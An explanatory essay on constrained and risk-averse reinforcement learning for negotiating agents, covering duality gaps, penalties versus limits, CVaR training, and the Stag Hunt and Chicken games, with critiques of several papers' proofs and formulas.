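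Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that a single agent's constrained problem has no duality gap if its rewards are bounded, it is free to randomise, and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). If a neural network represents the policy, the result holds approximately, and the error shrinks as the network gets better at imitating arbitrary policies.

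The proof starts from the share of time that an agent spends on each action in each situation, with later moments counting for less. Expected welfare and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a blend of theirs, so its welfare and cost are blends too. The curve of best achievable welfare against the limit is therefore concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the limit loosens. At any point on the curve where the conditions hold, there is a straight line that touches the curve and never passes below it. The slope of that line is the right λ, which is the welfare that a slightly looser limit would add for each extra breakdown it allows.

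Suppose an agent can choose, at the start of each encounter, to negotiate like either of the invented agents, Q or S. If breakdown scores zero, Q's welfare averages 8.928 and S's averages 6.972. With its breakdown rate limited to 0.5%, the agent does best by negotiating like Q a quarter of the time and like S otherwise, which brings it exactly to the limit and gives it an average welfare of 7.461. Moving from S to Q adds 1.956 units of welfare per encounter and 0.4 percentage points to the breakdown rate, so the right penalty is 1.956 divided by 0.004, or 489 per breakdown.

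### The right price can leave the choice open

But an agent trained with a penalty of 489 has no reason to choose this blend, because always negotiating like Q, always negotiating like S and any mixture of the two all get the same score. With a slightly lower penalty the agent should always act like Q, which exceeds the limit, and with a slightly higher one it should always act like S, which forgoes some welfare. The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the limit is one of the highest-scoring policies at the right penalty, but not that it is the only one.

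*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple task in which no fixed rewards guarantee that a robot meets its constraints. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a hallway between them. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can either stay or go back. The developer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each moment in the hallway and chooses a reward for each room. If both rooms' rewards are below 1, the robot returns to the hallway at every opportunity. If one room's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the robot stays in that room forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same, including those that never visit one of the rooms.

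Their solution is to keep changing the rewards while the robot is working. Whenever it has spent too little time in a room, the reward for that room rises until going there becomes worthwhile. Over a long run, the robot meets both requirements and comes close to the best possible result. It switches between policies, none of which would meet the requirements alone, so a developer can't stop the process and ship the current policy.

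This matters for bargaining because a partner's risk depends on how the agent behaves when they meet, not on its long-run average. If an agent kept its average breakdown rate at 0.5% by alternating between aggressive and cautious periods, a company that met it during an aggressive period would face a higher risk. An evaluator who tested it only during a cautious period would underestimate its average breakdown rate.

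### Two agents without a shared coin

With more than one agent, the penalised and constrained problems can differ even in their optimal value. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two agents always receive the same reward. Each chooses option 1 or option 2. A cost of 1 arises only if both choose option 2, and the average cost must not exceed ½.

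| | Second agent chooses 1 | Second agent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 1 | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| First agent chooses 2 | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second agent choose option 2. If they randomise independently, the expected reward is

3 − x − y + 3xy,

and the limit requires xy ≤ ½. For any given value of xy, the reward is highest when x + y is as small as possible, which is when x and y are equal. If both are zero, the reward is 3. If the agents go up to the limit, each chooses option 2 with a probability of √½, or about 71%, and the reward is 4.5 − √2, or about 3.09. Values in between are worse than one of these two, so 3.09 is the best the agents can do.

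Replacing the limit with a penalty gives the Lagrangian 3 − x − y + 3xy + λ(½ − xy). If one agent's probability is fixed, this expression is linear in the other's, so some pair of definite choices always reaches the maximum. If both agents choose option 1, the value is 3 + λ/2, and if both choose option 2, it is 4 − λ/2. Mismatched choices never give a higher value. The larger of the two values is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. This dual value exceeds the true optimum by about 0.41.

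At λ = 1, both pairs of choices maximise the penalised score. One of them is perfectly safe and has a reward of 3. The other has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, twice the limit. With a lower penalty, both agents always choose option 2 and break the limit. With a higher one, they always choose option 1. A large enough penalty therefore does keep the agents within the limit here, but it gives up the extra 0.09 that the limit would have allowed. The best policy under the limit has a penalised score of only 3.09 at any λ, so no penalty can lead the agents to it. (Alatur and colleagues first give the optimum correctly as about 3.09 but print it as 3 when they compare it with the dual value. The gap exists either way.)

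A shared coin would close the gap. If both agents chose option 2 on heads and option 1 on tails, they would always match, with an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of exactly ½. When they randomise independently, they mismatch about 41% of the time, which causes the loss. Alatur and colleagues explain that Paternain and colleagues' theorem would apply if the two agents were treated as a single agent that chooses both actions. But the solution may require the agents to coordinate their random choices, which they cannot do if each has to act alone.

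Negotiating agents from competing companies will often be in this position, because they act on separate instructions and may have no random signal that both can see and trust. Unlike the two agents in the example, they also have conflicting interests.

Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm without penalties. The agents start from a joint policy that meets the limit and improve it one agent at a time, staying within the limit at every step. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain much by changing only its own behaviour. The resulting policy need not be the best one. If the agents in the example start by always choosing option 1, neither can improve the reward alone, so it stays at 3.

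### Proofs for teams that close the gap too easily

Two other papers from the same year, both by Khan and Subramanian, claim that teams of cooperating agents have no duality gap. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) considers teams whose members have different information but share a goal, as the agents in the example above do. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) develops the result further. Both papers explicitly rule out a shared coin, so each agent randomises on its own, with "no common randomness".

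The proof has a flaw at this point. It uses a theorem that requires a *convex* set of policies, meaning that the average of any two policies in the set is also in the set. Khan and Subramanian apply the theorem to the set of policies in which the agents randomise independently. This set isn't convex, because the average of "both always choose option 1" and "both always choose option 2" is the shared coin, which the agents can't produce by randomising independently.

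The proof is flawed, but its conclusion is partly true. Khan and Subramanian's agents act over an endless series of rounds, and each round counts for a fixed fraction, the *discount factor*, of the one before. If the discount factor is ½, the first round has as much weight as all later rounds together. Agents who play the game above in every round, and never observe each other's choices, can then use the round number in place of the coin. They agree to choose option 2 in the first round and option 1 from then on, which gives them 3.5 on average and keeps them at the limit. A schedule of this kind also exists for every discount factor above ½.

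If the discount factor is below ½, the first round outweighs all later rounds combined, so no schedule can divide the weight equally. The gap then remains, even though the example satisfies the theorem's conditions. Both papers claim that the theorem holds for all discount factors, but this can't be right. Researchers usually choose discount factors close to 1, where timing can often replace a coin toss, but two companies that negotiate only once have no series of rounds.

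Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) have a similar problem in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They rely on Paternain and colleagues' single-agent theorem to claim that there is no duality gap, but they consider only policies in which each agent chooses independently based on its own current situation. Alatur and colleagues' game is a counterexample for such policies at any discount factor, because the policies cannot depend on the time step. In practice, the agents exchange messages before each move and so can coordinate their actions, which may make the problem less serious than the theory suggests.

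| Work | Who chooses | Shared randomness? | Is the gap really zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | One agent | Not needed | Yes, under the stated conditions |
| Alatur and colleagues | Several agents | No | Not in general |
| Khan and Subramanian | A team with different information | No | Not for every discount factor |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | A team, each member by its own situation | No | Not in general |

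### An agent that no penalty selects

An evaluator who compares finished agents faces a simpler version of the problem, because agents P, Q, R and S have fixed breakdown rates and the evaluator only has to pick one. Suppose a breakdown scores zero before any penalty, and the evaluator then subtracts λ for each breakdown. P has the highest score when λ is below about 73, Q when λ is between about 73 and 489, and S when λ is above 489.

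R scores below P however large the penalty on the breakdown rate, because R has a lower average and breaks down twice as often. Raising the penalty only increases P's lead. To select R, an evaluator would have to penalize a walk-away less than a fight, or use a measure of the worst outcomes.

Now add a fifth agent, T, which has an average welfare of 7.5 and a breakdown rate of 0.6%. T looks like a sensible compromise between Q and S. Under a limit of 0.6%, only S and T qualify, and T is better by 0.528. But it does not win at any penalty:

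| Penalty weight λ | P | Q | R | S | T | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8 | 8.528 | 5.68 | 6.772 | 7.2 | P |
| 300 | 3.8 | 6.528 | −4.32 | 5.772 | 5.7 | Q |
| 489 | 0.02 | 5.016 | −11.88 | 5.016 | 4.566 | Q and S tie |
| 800 | −6.2 | 2.528 | −24.32 | 3.772 | 2.7 | S |

T beats Q only if λ is above 714, where T's lower breakdown rate counts for enough. T beats S only if λ is below 264, so no value of λ makes T beat both.

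The reason is the same as in the two-agent game. An even mixture of Q and S would also break down in 0.6% of encounters, but its welfare would average 7.95, compared with 7.5 for T. Any penalty that makes T score higher than one of the two makes the other score higher than T. Ignoring T is correct if the evaluator's client can use Q for half of its negotiations and S for the rest. But if the client has to use one agent for all of them, T is the best option within the limit, and an evaluator who reports only the winner at each penalty would never mention it.

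A penalty can still select the right agent when the gap is positive. Under a limit of 0.5%, only S qualifies, and any penalty above 489 selects it, although a mixture of Q and S would do better. So whether a penalty can replace a limit depends on the limit as well as the available agents.

A penalty can select T if it applies only to the part of an agent's breakdown rate above 0.6%. S and T then incur no penalty, and T scores highest if the penalty is more than 714 for each excess breakdown. A high enough penalty of this kind can reproduce the choice made under any limit that at least one agent on the list meets. But it is the limit in another form, because the evaluator still has to decide where the excess begins. It is also hard to use in ordinary training. A reward given after each encounter can penalize a breakdown, but it can't depend on the agent's overall breakdown rate unless the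 developer keeps a running count.

### Taking a penalty to a new setting

A developer may still find, by trial and error, a penalty that keeps breakdowns below the limit. Suppose a penalty of 600 selects S, which meets a limit of 0.5%. The developer then uses the same penalty for negotiations where each agreement is worth ten times as much. The agents' breakdown rates are unchanged, but P now scores 98 − 12 = 86, Q scores 84.48 and S scores 67.32. The penalty therefore selects P, which breaks down in 2% of encounters, four times the limit. The limit would have selected S in both settings, because it applies to the percentage of encounters that break down, whatever the size of the deals.

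Changing the partners causes a different problem. If tougher partners double every agent's breakdown rate and the deals are worth the same as before, a penalty of 600 still selects S, even though S now breaks down in 0.8% of encounters. An evaluator who applied the limit would discover that no agent qualifies, but one who used only the penalty would not.

The general reason, according to Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, is that the penalty that matches a given limit depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which the developer usually doesn't know in advance. Paternain and colleagues add that a penalty has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces, so finding the right one can be as hard as the learning problem itself. Some training methods avoid part of this work by adjusting λ automatically, raising the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering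 it when the agent is below it. But they still need the limit as an input, and the value they find is only right for the environment in which they found it.

The limit selects S in the more valuable negotiations, but S may not be the right choice there. If a fight does the same damage as before and the deals are worth ten times as much, it may be reasonable to accept more fights. A penalty that reflects the actual damage allows for this. A penalty of 600 becomes a problem if the developer chose it only because it happened to produce the desired breakdown rate.

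### What a penalty does better

Limits also have a weakness, because a tiny difference near the threshold can decide whether an agent is accepted. If one agent has an average welfare of 9 and a breakdown rate of 0.51%, and another has an average of 7 and a rate of 0.49%, a limit of 0.5% rejects the first and accepts the second. Over 100,000 encounters, the first would break down 20 more times than the second but produce 200,000 more units of welfare, or 10,000 for each additional breakdown. The limit would also give an agent no credit for cutting its rate from 0.49% to 0.1%. Under a penalty, a reduction of a given size counts the same wherever it occurs.

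Penalties also let an evaluator see how much task performance is lost as safety increases. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained teams of up to ten simulated agents to cover a set of landmarks without bumping into one another. Their system learns to predict progress and collisions separately and combines the two predictions only when it chooses an action, so the user can change λ after training. Among the results for teams of three with λ between 0.05 and 1, the paper cites 70–82% coverage of the landmarks at 93–99% safety. An evaluator who sees the range of results can decide how much coverage to give up for safety without setting a limit beforehand.

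Very high penalties made matters worse in these experiments. At settings of 5 or more, the agents moved erratically to avoid any predicted collision, which could lead to new ones. A higher penalty should not make failures more frequent for an agent that maximises its penalised score. Suppose policy A is best at one penalty and policy B is best at a higher one. If B failed more often than A, raising the penalty would lower B's score more than A's, so B could not have become the better policy. But a trained system only approximates the best policy, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' system predicts collisions on the assumption that the agents will ignore collisions from the next step on. A developer who raises λ for safety should therefore check that failures have become rarer.

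An evaluator who prefers a limit can still use λ to find out how much welfare the limit gives up. Choosing S over Q to meet a 0.5% limit avoids four breakdowns in 1,000 encounters and gives up 1,956 units of welfare, or 489 for each breakdown avoided. A fight leaves the parties at −90, so applying the limit means treating a fight as more than five times as bad as its welfare score, and the evaluator should be able to explain why.

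## Does training against the worst outcomes make agents more cooperative?

A developer can also train an agent directly on its worst outcomes by rewarding it for its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases. An agent that is still learning can improve its worst outcomes by starting fewer fights, but also by never relying on anyone, so the same training can make agents more peaceful in one game and less cooperative in another. At a tail fraction of 5%, CVaR selected R, the invented agent that walks away but never fights. R's behaviour was fixed, however, so that result doesn't establish that training on CVaR would prevent conflict.

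### Learning only from failures

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method for training against the worst outcomes. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm keeps only the fraction α with the lowest scores. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, with a stronger correction the further a score is below the cutoff. With 400 episodes and α = 5%, the agent learns from 20 episodes and discards the other 380.

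Training only on the worst episodes slows learning and can stop it altogether, because the ignored episodes include all those that went well. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route demands a payment that averages 32 points. The short route is better on average, but the long route is better for the worst 5% of episodes. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned that the long route was good.

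In most training steps, the worst episodes were those in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. They all scored exactly −32, which was also the cutoff for the tail. None scored below the cutoff, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. A negotiating agent could easily get stuck in the same way. Suppose that early in training it fails to reach a deal in 30% of its talks, and that every failure scores zero and every deal scores more. In a batch of 400 talks, about 120 would score zero. The worst 20 would then all be zeros, and the agent would learn nothing from either its failures or its deals.

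Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping such a plateau shrinks exponentially with batch size. For example, if a quarter of the episodes share the lowest score, α is 5% and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million.

The solution has two parts. Training starts at α = 100%, where the agent learns from every episode, and α falls to its final value over the first 80% of training. The algorithm also samples harsh conditions more often, such as episodes with a guard that imposes a large penalty, so that the agent still learns about danger while α is high. In the maze, lowering α gradually without the extra sampling produced an agent that took the short route, and sampling harsh conditions alone left the agent unable to learn from successful episodes. The agent learned the long route only when training combined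 the two. In a driving game with α = 1%, the standard method had a worse CVaR than training that ignored risk. For a negotiating agent, the harsh conditions would include difficult partners, so a developer needs some control over whom the agent meets in training.

Researchers have recently applied CVaR to language models too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that does not require sorting:

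CVaR(α) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)]/α }.

Here Z is the outcome and η is a threshold that the system learns along with the model. Each shortfall below the threshold is multiplied by 1/α. For agent P at α = 5%, the best threshold is 10, which is the value of an agreement, and the formula gives −30, the same result as sorting.

Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution later. They also compare models trained at one α and tested at another. On a benchmark for harmful answers, where higher scores are safer, a small model trained at α = 10% scored 8.48 on its worst 20% of answers, and one trained at α = 90% scored 5.57. On the worst 80%, which is close to a plain average, the α = 10% model still scored slightly higher, 9.14 to 8.74, so tail training apparently did not lower near-average performance here. It may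 have done so when the models completed film reviews and had to sound positive. The α = 10% model scored 0.79 on the worst 80% and the other scored 0.89, but this difference is well within the reported spread of about 0.25. In all of these tests the model only answers a prompt, and no partner reacts to its caution.

### Teams with a shared reward

Two well-known methods extend tail-risk training to several agents, but only to teams whose members all receive the same reward. *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains teams to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for every action and picks the action with the highest CVaR. A separate network adjusts α during play by comparing an agent's current estimates with its history. Qiu and colleagues report clearly better results than earlier methods on many of the tasks.

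Agents that each choose carefully don't necessarily make a careful team. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *RiskQ* that the risk of a total generally isn't the sum of the risks of its parts. For example, the median of the sum of two uncertain amounts usually differs from the sum of their medians. They therefore require that the actions the agents choose separately match those a central planner would choose for the team under the same risk measure. They say RMIX meets this requirement only at α = 100%, where CVaR is the plain average. RiskQ meets it by constructing each quantile of the team's return from the corresponding quantiles of its members.

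In a team like this, an agent that holds back and causes a defeat also lowers its own reward. But a company that holds back in a negotiation may protect itself at its partner's expense, and neither method addresses that problem.

### Trust in the Stag Hunt

The *Stag Hunt* is the standard example of cooperation that depends on trust. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can settle for a hare. A hunter who goes after the stag alone fails. Two companies are in a similar position if a joint project pays off only when both adapt their systems, and each must pay for the work before it knows whether the other will do the same. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

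| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5 for each | −5 for the agent, 2 for the partner |
| Agent plays safe | 2 for the agent, −5 for the partner | 2 for each |

Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns the agent 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5 on average, and playing safe always earns 2. An agent that maximises its average payoff therefore cooperates if it is at least 70% sure that its partner will cooperate.

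Now suppose the agent maximises the CVaR of its own payoff. Playing safe still scores 2. If the chance of disappointment, 1 − q, is α or more, the tail contains nothing but disappointments, and cooperating scores −5. Otherwise it scores 5 − 10(1 − q)/α, which is at least 2 if

q ≥ 1 − 0.3α.

At α = 10%, the agent cooperates only if it is at least 97% sure that its partner will too. If it is only 80% sure, it plays safe and earns 2, although cooperating would earn it 3 on average. Joint welfare, the sum of the two payoffs, falls much more, from an average of 7.4 if the agent cooperates to −1.6 if it plays safe, because the partner will usually cooperate alone and lose 5.

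Two agents that both play safe get 2 each when they could have had 5 each. This is still a breakdown in cooperation, even though neither has attacked the other.

### Whose worst case?

A developer could train the agent on the tail of joint welfare instead. The total is 10 if both cooperate, 4 if both play safe and −3 if only one cooperates. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the average total is 13q − 3 when the agent cooperates and 4 − 7q when it plays safe. An agent that maximises average joint welfare therefore cooperates if it is at least 35% sure that its partner will, which is half the level it would need if it maximised only its own payoff.

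At α = 10%, cooperating and playing safe score the same when the partner's probability of cooperating, q, is between 10% and 90%. The total is −3 whenever one of the two cooperates and the other plays safe. For q in this range, that mismatch has a probability of at least 10% whichever choice the agent makes, so the worst 10% of outcomes all total −3. Cooperating is strictly better only when q is above 90%, and playing safe is strictly better only when q is below 10%.

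| Tail fraction α | CVaR of the agent's own payoff | CVaR of joint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | cooperate from 70% | cooperate from 35% |
| 50% | cooperate from 85% | cooperate from 50% |
| 25% | cooperate from 92.5% | cooperate above 75%, tie from 25% to 75% |
| 10% | cooperate from 97% | cooperate above 90%, tie from 10% to 90% |
| 5% | cooperate from 98.5% | cooperate above 95%, tie from 5% to 95% |

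Unlike the selfish measure, the joint measure never makes the agent refuse a partner that it is 80% sure of. But at small tail fractions, it scores cooperating and refusing equally. This tie is a plateau like the one in Greenberg and colleagues' maze, and training may leave the agent with whatever behaviour it started with. A developer who wants cooperation could break the tie with average joint welfare, which favours cooperating once the agent is at least 35% sure of its partner.

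"We trained the agent to avoid bad outcomes" is therefore an incomplete description, because it omits whose outcomes they are. With the same partner and the same α, an agent that is 92% sure its partner will cooperate will play safe if it is trained on its own worst outcomes, but will cooperate if it is trained on the pair's.

### Paranoia and a proposed cure

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) argues that risk aversion makes cooperation harder to sustain when agents learn side by side. A learning agent occasionally tries something new, and its partner may mistake the experiment for betrayal. If the partner then retreats to the safe option, the first agent has less reason to cooperate, and both may end up playing safe permanently. The paper claims that making agents more cautious about their payoffs shrinks the range of beliefs at which they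 cooperate, even though caution would seem to protect them from this noise.

They use a relative of CVaR called entropic value at risk and approximate it by the average payoff minus β times the standard deviation, where a higher β means more caution. Playing safe has no variation, so only cooperation loses value. Their formula for the new threshold is

p* + β√(p*(1 − p*))/Δ,

where p* is the ordinary threshold (70% in the example) and Δ is the difference between the best and worst payoff from cooperating (here 10).

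The direction of the effect is right and agrees with the CVaR calculation. But the division by Δ appears to be a mistake, because it does not follow from the paper's derivation. It would also make the threshold depend on the unit of money. If the companies counted their payoffs in cents instead of dollars, Δ would be 100 times larger and the effect of caution would almost disappear, even though the game was the same. At β = 1, the printed formula gives a threshold of about 75%. Solving the underlying equation directly gives 94%, so the error understates the paper's point.

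Ganguly and colleagues propose to apply the caution to the agent's learning steps instead of its payoffs. Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner cooperates. Whenever the agent has cooperated, RATTL multiplies the resulting update by a trust factor:

τ = 1/(1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)).

The factor is 1 for a fully predictable partner and falls as the partner becomes less predictable. With β = 1 and an estimate of 70%, it is about 0.83, so the agent learns 17% less from each attempt at cooperation. Updates after playing safe stay at full strength because the payoff for playing safe doesn't depend on the partner.

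The paper's own starting condition implies that this lowers the threshold for cooperation only in some cases, although the paper claims that it always does. An update compares each payoff with the agent's recent average reward, so shrinking the update pulls the apparent value of cooperating towards that average. If the agent has recently averaged 5, this reduces the effect of bad payoffs, and with β = 1 the threshold falls from 70% to 63%. If it has recently averaged zero, the same factor reduces the effect of good payoffs, and the threshold rises to about 74%. The method should therefore help agents that already cooperate to keep cooperating through a run of bad payoffs, which is its stated purpose, but it may make it harder to start cooperating.

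In the main experiment, an agent played the Stag Hunt for 3,000 episodes against a partner that drew its strategy at random. The agent learned to cooperate steadily with β = 1, which damps the updates, and to play safe with β = −1, which amplifies them. An agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that ignores risk, cooperated about 63% of the time. Joint welfare, as a multiple of what the most cautious strategy would produce, was 2.88 for β = 1, 2.51 for PPO and 1.27 for β = −1. When Ganguly and colleagues added noise to the partner's strategy, the agent with β = 1 still cooperated more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for PPO and 10% for β = −1.

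The effect of risk aversion is hard to judge from these numbers because the labels conflict. The theory treats a positive β as risk-averse, but the main experiment calls β = 1 "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse". A second experiment uses the theory's labels and finds the opposite ranking. When 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, agents with β = 1 or 2 eventually cooperated only about half the time, while agents with β = −1 or zero stayed above 90%. The two results would be compatible if the second experiment applied risk aversion to payoffs. If it applied RATTL's trust factor, the proposed solution failed under heavy noise.

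The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold for this Stag Hunt at β = 1. Its formula for RATTL predicts 68%, but its table of predictions lists 58%. In addition, the partner in the main experiment plays random strategies and does not learn. If those strategies favour neither move on average, as their description suggests, an agent that always cooperates would earn 0 per round with the payoffs above, compared with 2 for playing safe. Joint welfare would rise from 0.5 to 3.5, but few companies would want a negotiator that accepts a lower payoff for itself to achieve this.

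Anyone can check the argument about thresholds with a few lines of algebra, so it does not depend on these experiments. The evidence that RATTL solves the problem is much weaker, and all of it comes from a game with two moves.

### Optimism in teams

If caution about payoffs raises the threshold for cooperation, the opposite attitude should lower it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for teams. Their agents value an uncertain return Z at

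(1/β) log E[e^(βZ)],

which gives extra weight to good outcomes. The higher β is, the more optimistic the agent. (A positive β here means seeking risk, the reverse of its meaning in Ganguly and colleagues' theory.) In the Stag Hunt above, an agent with β = 0.1 would cooperate if it were 59% sure of its partner, and one with β = 0.5 would need to be only 22% sure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where two agents do best if they meet at one location but lose 10 points if one of them strays from it. A second meeting point is worth less but is less sensitive to mistakes. Agents that maximised their average return mostly settled on the second point, while optimistic agents usually found the first. In a harder task, two agents had to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2 and ordinary learning scored 167.1, averaged over ten runs each. With so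 few runs, this gain of about 1% could be due to chance, although the optimistic agents' results also varied less. The experiments don't include a risk-averse agent, so they support optimism over neutrality but don't measure the harm done by caution.

Zhang and colleagues state that their agents all have identical rewards, which keeps their optimism aligned. Having identical rewards matters in bargaining. An agent that cooperates when it is only 22% sure its partner will too loses an average of 2.8 units per round if its estimate is right. A teammate would share that loss and have a reason to change, but in the Stag Hunt a partner that plays safe gets 2 whatever the agent does.

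### Where the bold move starts the fight

A defender of tail-risk training can reply that the Stag Hunt is the wrong model for dangerous conflicts. In the Stag Hunt the risky move is to cooperate, but in many disputes it is to refuse to back down. The usual model of such a dispute is *Chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Here is a simplified version:

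| | Partner gives way | Partner holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds firm | 5 for the agent, 2 for the partner | −5 for each |
| Agent gives way | 2 for each | 2 for the agent, 5 for the partner |

The agent now gets 5 for holding firm if its partner gives way, −5 if its partner also holds firm, and 2 for giving way. (In most versions, giving way earns more if the partner gives way too.) These are the same payoffs as before, so the thresholds are also the same. An agent that maximises its average payoff holds firm if it is at least 70% sure that its partner will give way. An agent trained on CVaR at α = 10% must be at least 97% sure, and this time the higher threshold prevents fights.

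Suppose agents from a large population meet at random and gradually switch to whichever move scores better. In Chicken, holding firm becomes less attractive as more agents do it, so the population settles where the two moves score the same. With average payoffs, 30% of agents hold firm, and 9% of encounters are fights, in which both agents hold firm. With CVaR at α = 10%, only 3% hold firm, and about 0.09% of encounters are fights. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation becomes more attractive as more agents cooperate, so it spreads if the initial share of cooperators is above a threshold and dies out if it is below. The threshold is 70% with average payoffs and 97% with CVaR.

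The choice between the agent's own tail and the joint tail matters less in Chicken, because training on either makes the agent cautious. If both agents hold firm, their joint welfare is −10, and no other combination gives less than 4. An agent trained on the joint tail at α = 10% holds firm only if it is about 98% sure that its partner will give way.

The argument against risk aversion in *The Price of Paranoia* doesn't extend to real games of Chicken. The paper's table of predictions includes a game called Chicken, but the payoffs in that row are 4 for joint cooperation, 2 for playing safe and −1 for cooperating alone, which makes it another Stag Hunt.

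Avoiding fights has a drawback here too. A partner that knows an agent gives way unless it is 97% sure of winning can hold firm every time and take 5 while the agent gets 2. The evaluator would record no breakdowns but a very uneven division of the gains.

A single negotiation can contain both games. When the manufacturer's agent decides whether to insist on $75,000 for the pumps, it is playing something like Chicken, and tail aversion makes it more likely to concede. When it decides whether to reveal its true price limit in the hope that the supplier will do the same, it is playing something closer to a Stag Hunt, and tail aversion makes it less likely to reveal it. If the agents need that information to find a deal, withholding it may cause the breakdowns that the training was supposed to prevent.

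### Limiting the tail instead of maximising it

Training an agent only on CVaR does not reward it for improving outcomes outside the tail. A developer can instead train it to maximise its average payoff subject to a floor on its CVaR. In the Stag Hunt with α = 10%, a floor of 2 gives the same 97% threshold as before, because cooperating must then at least match playing safe on CVaR. A floor of −1 lowers the threshold to 94%, and a floor of −4 to 91%.

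Changing the floor alone cannot produce every threshold, however. If the partner has at least a 10% chance of playing safe, the worst 10% of outcomes from cooperating are all −5. Any floor above −5 then rules out cooperation with that partner, at least for an agent that does not randomise. A floor of −5 rules out nothing, so the threshold returns to 70%. To get a threshold of 80%, the developer would have to widen the tail, for example to 50% with a floor of 1.

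A floor on the agent's payoff also treats a disappointment in the Stag Hunt and a collision in Chicken as equally bad, because the agent loses 5 in either case. The developer can avoid this by limiting a separate measure of the harm from conflict. Suppose a collision counts as a harm of 5, nothing else counts as harm, and the average harm in the worst 10% of cases must not exceed 0.5. In Chicken, the agent may then hold firm only if the chance of a collision is at most 1%. The limit never applies in the Stag Hunt, which has no collisions, so the agent still cooperates if it is at least 70% sure that its partner will.

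*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a limit of this kind to LLM agents that carry out multi-step tasks and may come under attack. Fixed rules and a language model assign a cost to each step, separately from how well the agent does its task. The risk measure is an average of the highest costs, with more weight on the more extreme ones, and it must stay within a budget for the whole task. Before a step, the system samples several possible results of an action and checks whether the tail of their costs fits within the remaining budget. In one test with Llama 3 70B, the defence cut the share of successful attacks from 87.75% to 43.5%.

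Pan and colleagues did not study bargaining, but a shared budget would suit talks that escalate gradually. An agent that opened with a threat would use up part of its budget and have to be more conciliatory later. A separate limit on each message would let it make any number of threats, as long as each was acceptable on its own. The agent would also need a model of its partner, because the danger of a threat depends on the partner's reply, and a few sampled replies can easily miss a rare violent one.

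The developer must still decide which losses count as conflict. In the Stag Hunt, a partner that adapted its systems and then lost 5 because the agent played safe might go to court. Playing safe would then also carry a risk of conflict, and if the limit left out that risk, the agent's most provocative move would count as harmless.

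## Can any agent guarantee that bargaining will not break down?

An evaluator can set the limit on breakdowns at any level, including zero. But in many negotiations, two agents that each do the best they can for their owners will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both, mainly because neither side knows how much the deal is worth to the other. All such agents fail a limit of zero, and in one standard case they cannot even meet a limit of 40%.

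### A theorem about private values

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a seller with a single object and one potential buyer, under these conditions:

- Each party knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere within a certain range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
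- Both parties care only about their average gain in money, and each chooses its best strategy given the other's strategy.
- Neither party has to take part if it expects to lose by doing so, and no outsider adds money.

They prove that no bargaining rules can then produce a sale in every encounter where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The theorem covers all possible rules because of a result called the *revelation principle*. Under any rules, a mediator could ask both parties for their values and then play their strategies for them. Neither would have a reason to lie, because the strategies were already the best ones for their true values. It is therefore enough to show that no mediator who gets honest answers can arrange every worthwhile sale.

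Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a proof that shows the difficulty clearly. Suppose the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer. A mediator can get both to report their values honestly by charging the buyer the seller's value, $40, and paying the seller the buyer's value, $60. Neither can get a better price by lying, because its own report affects only whether the sale happens. But each party gains the full surplus of $20, so the mediator pays out $20 more than it collects.

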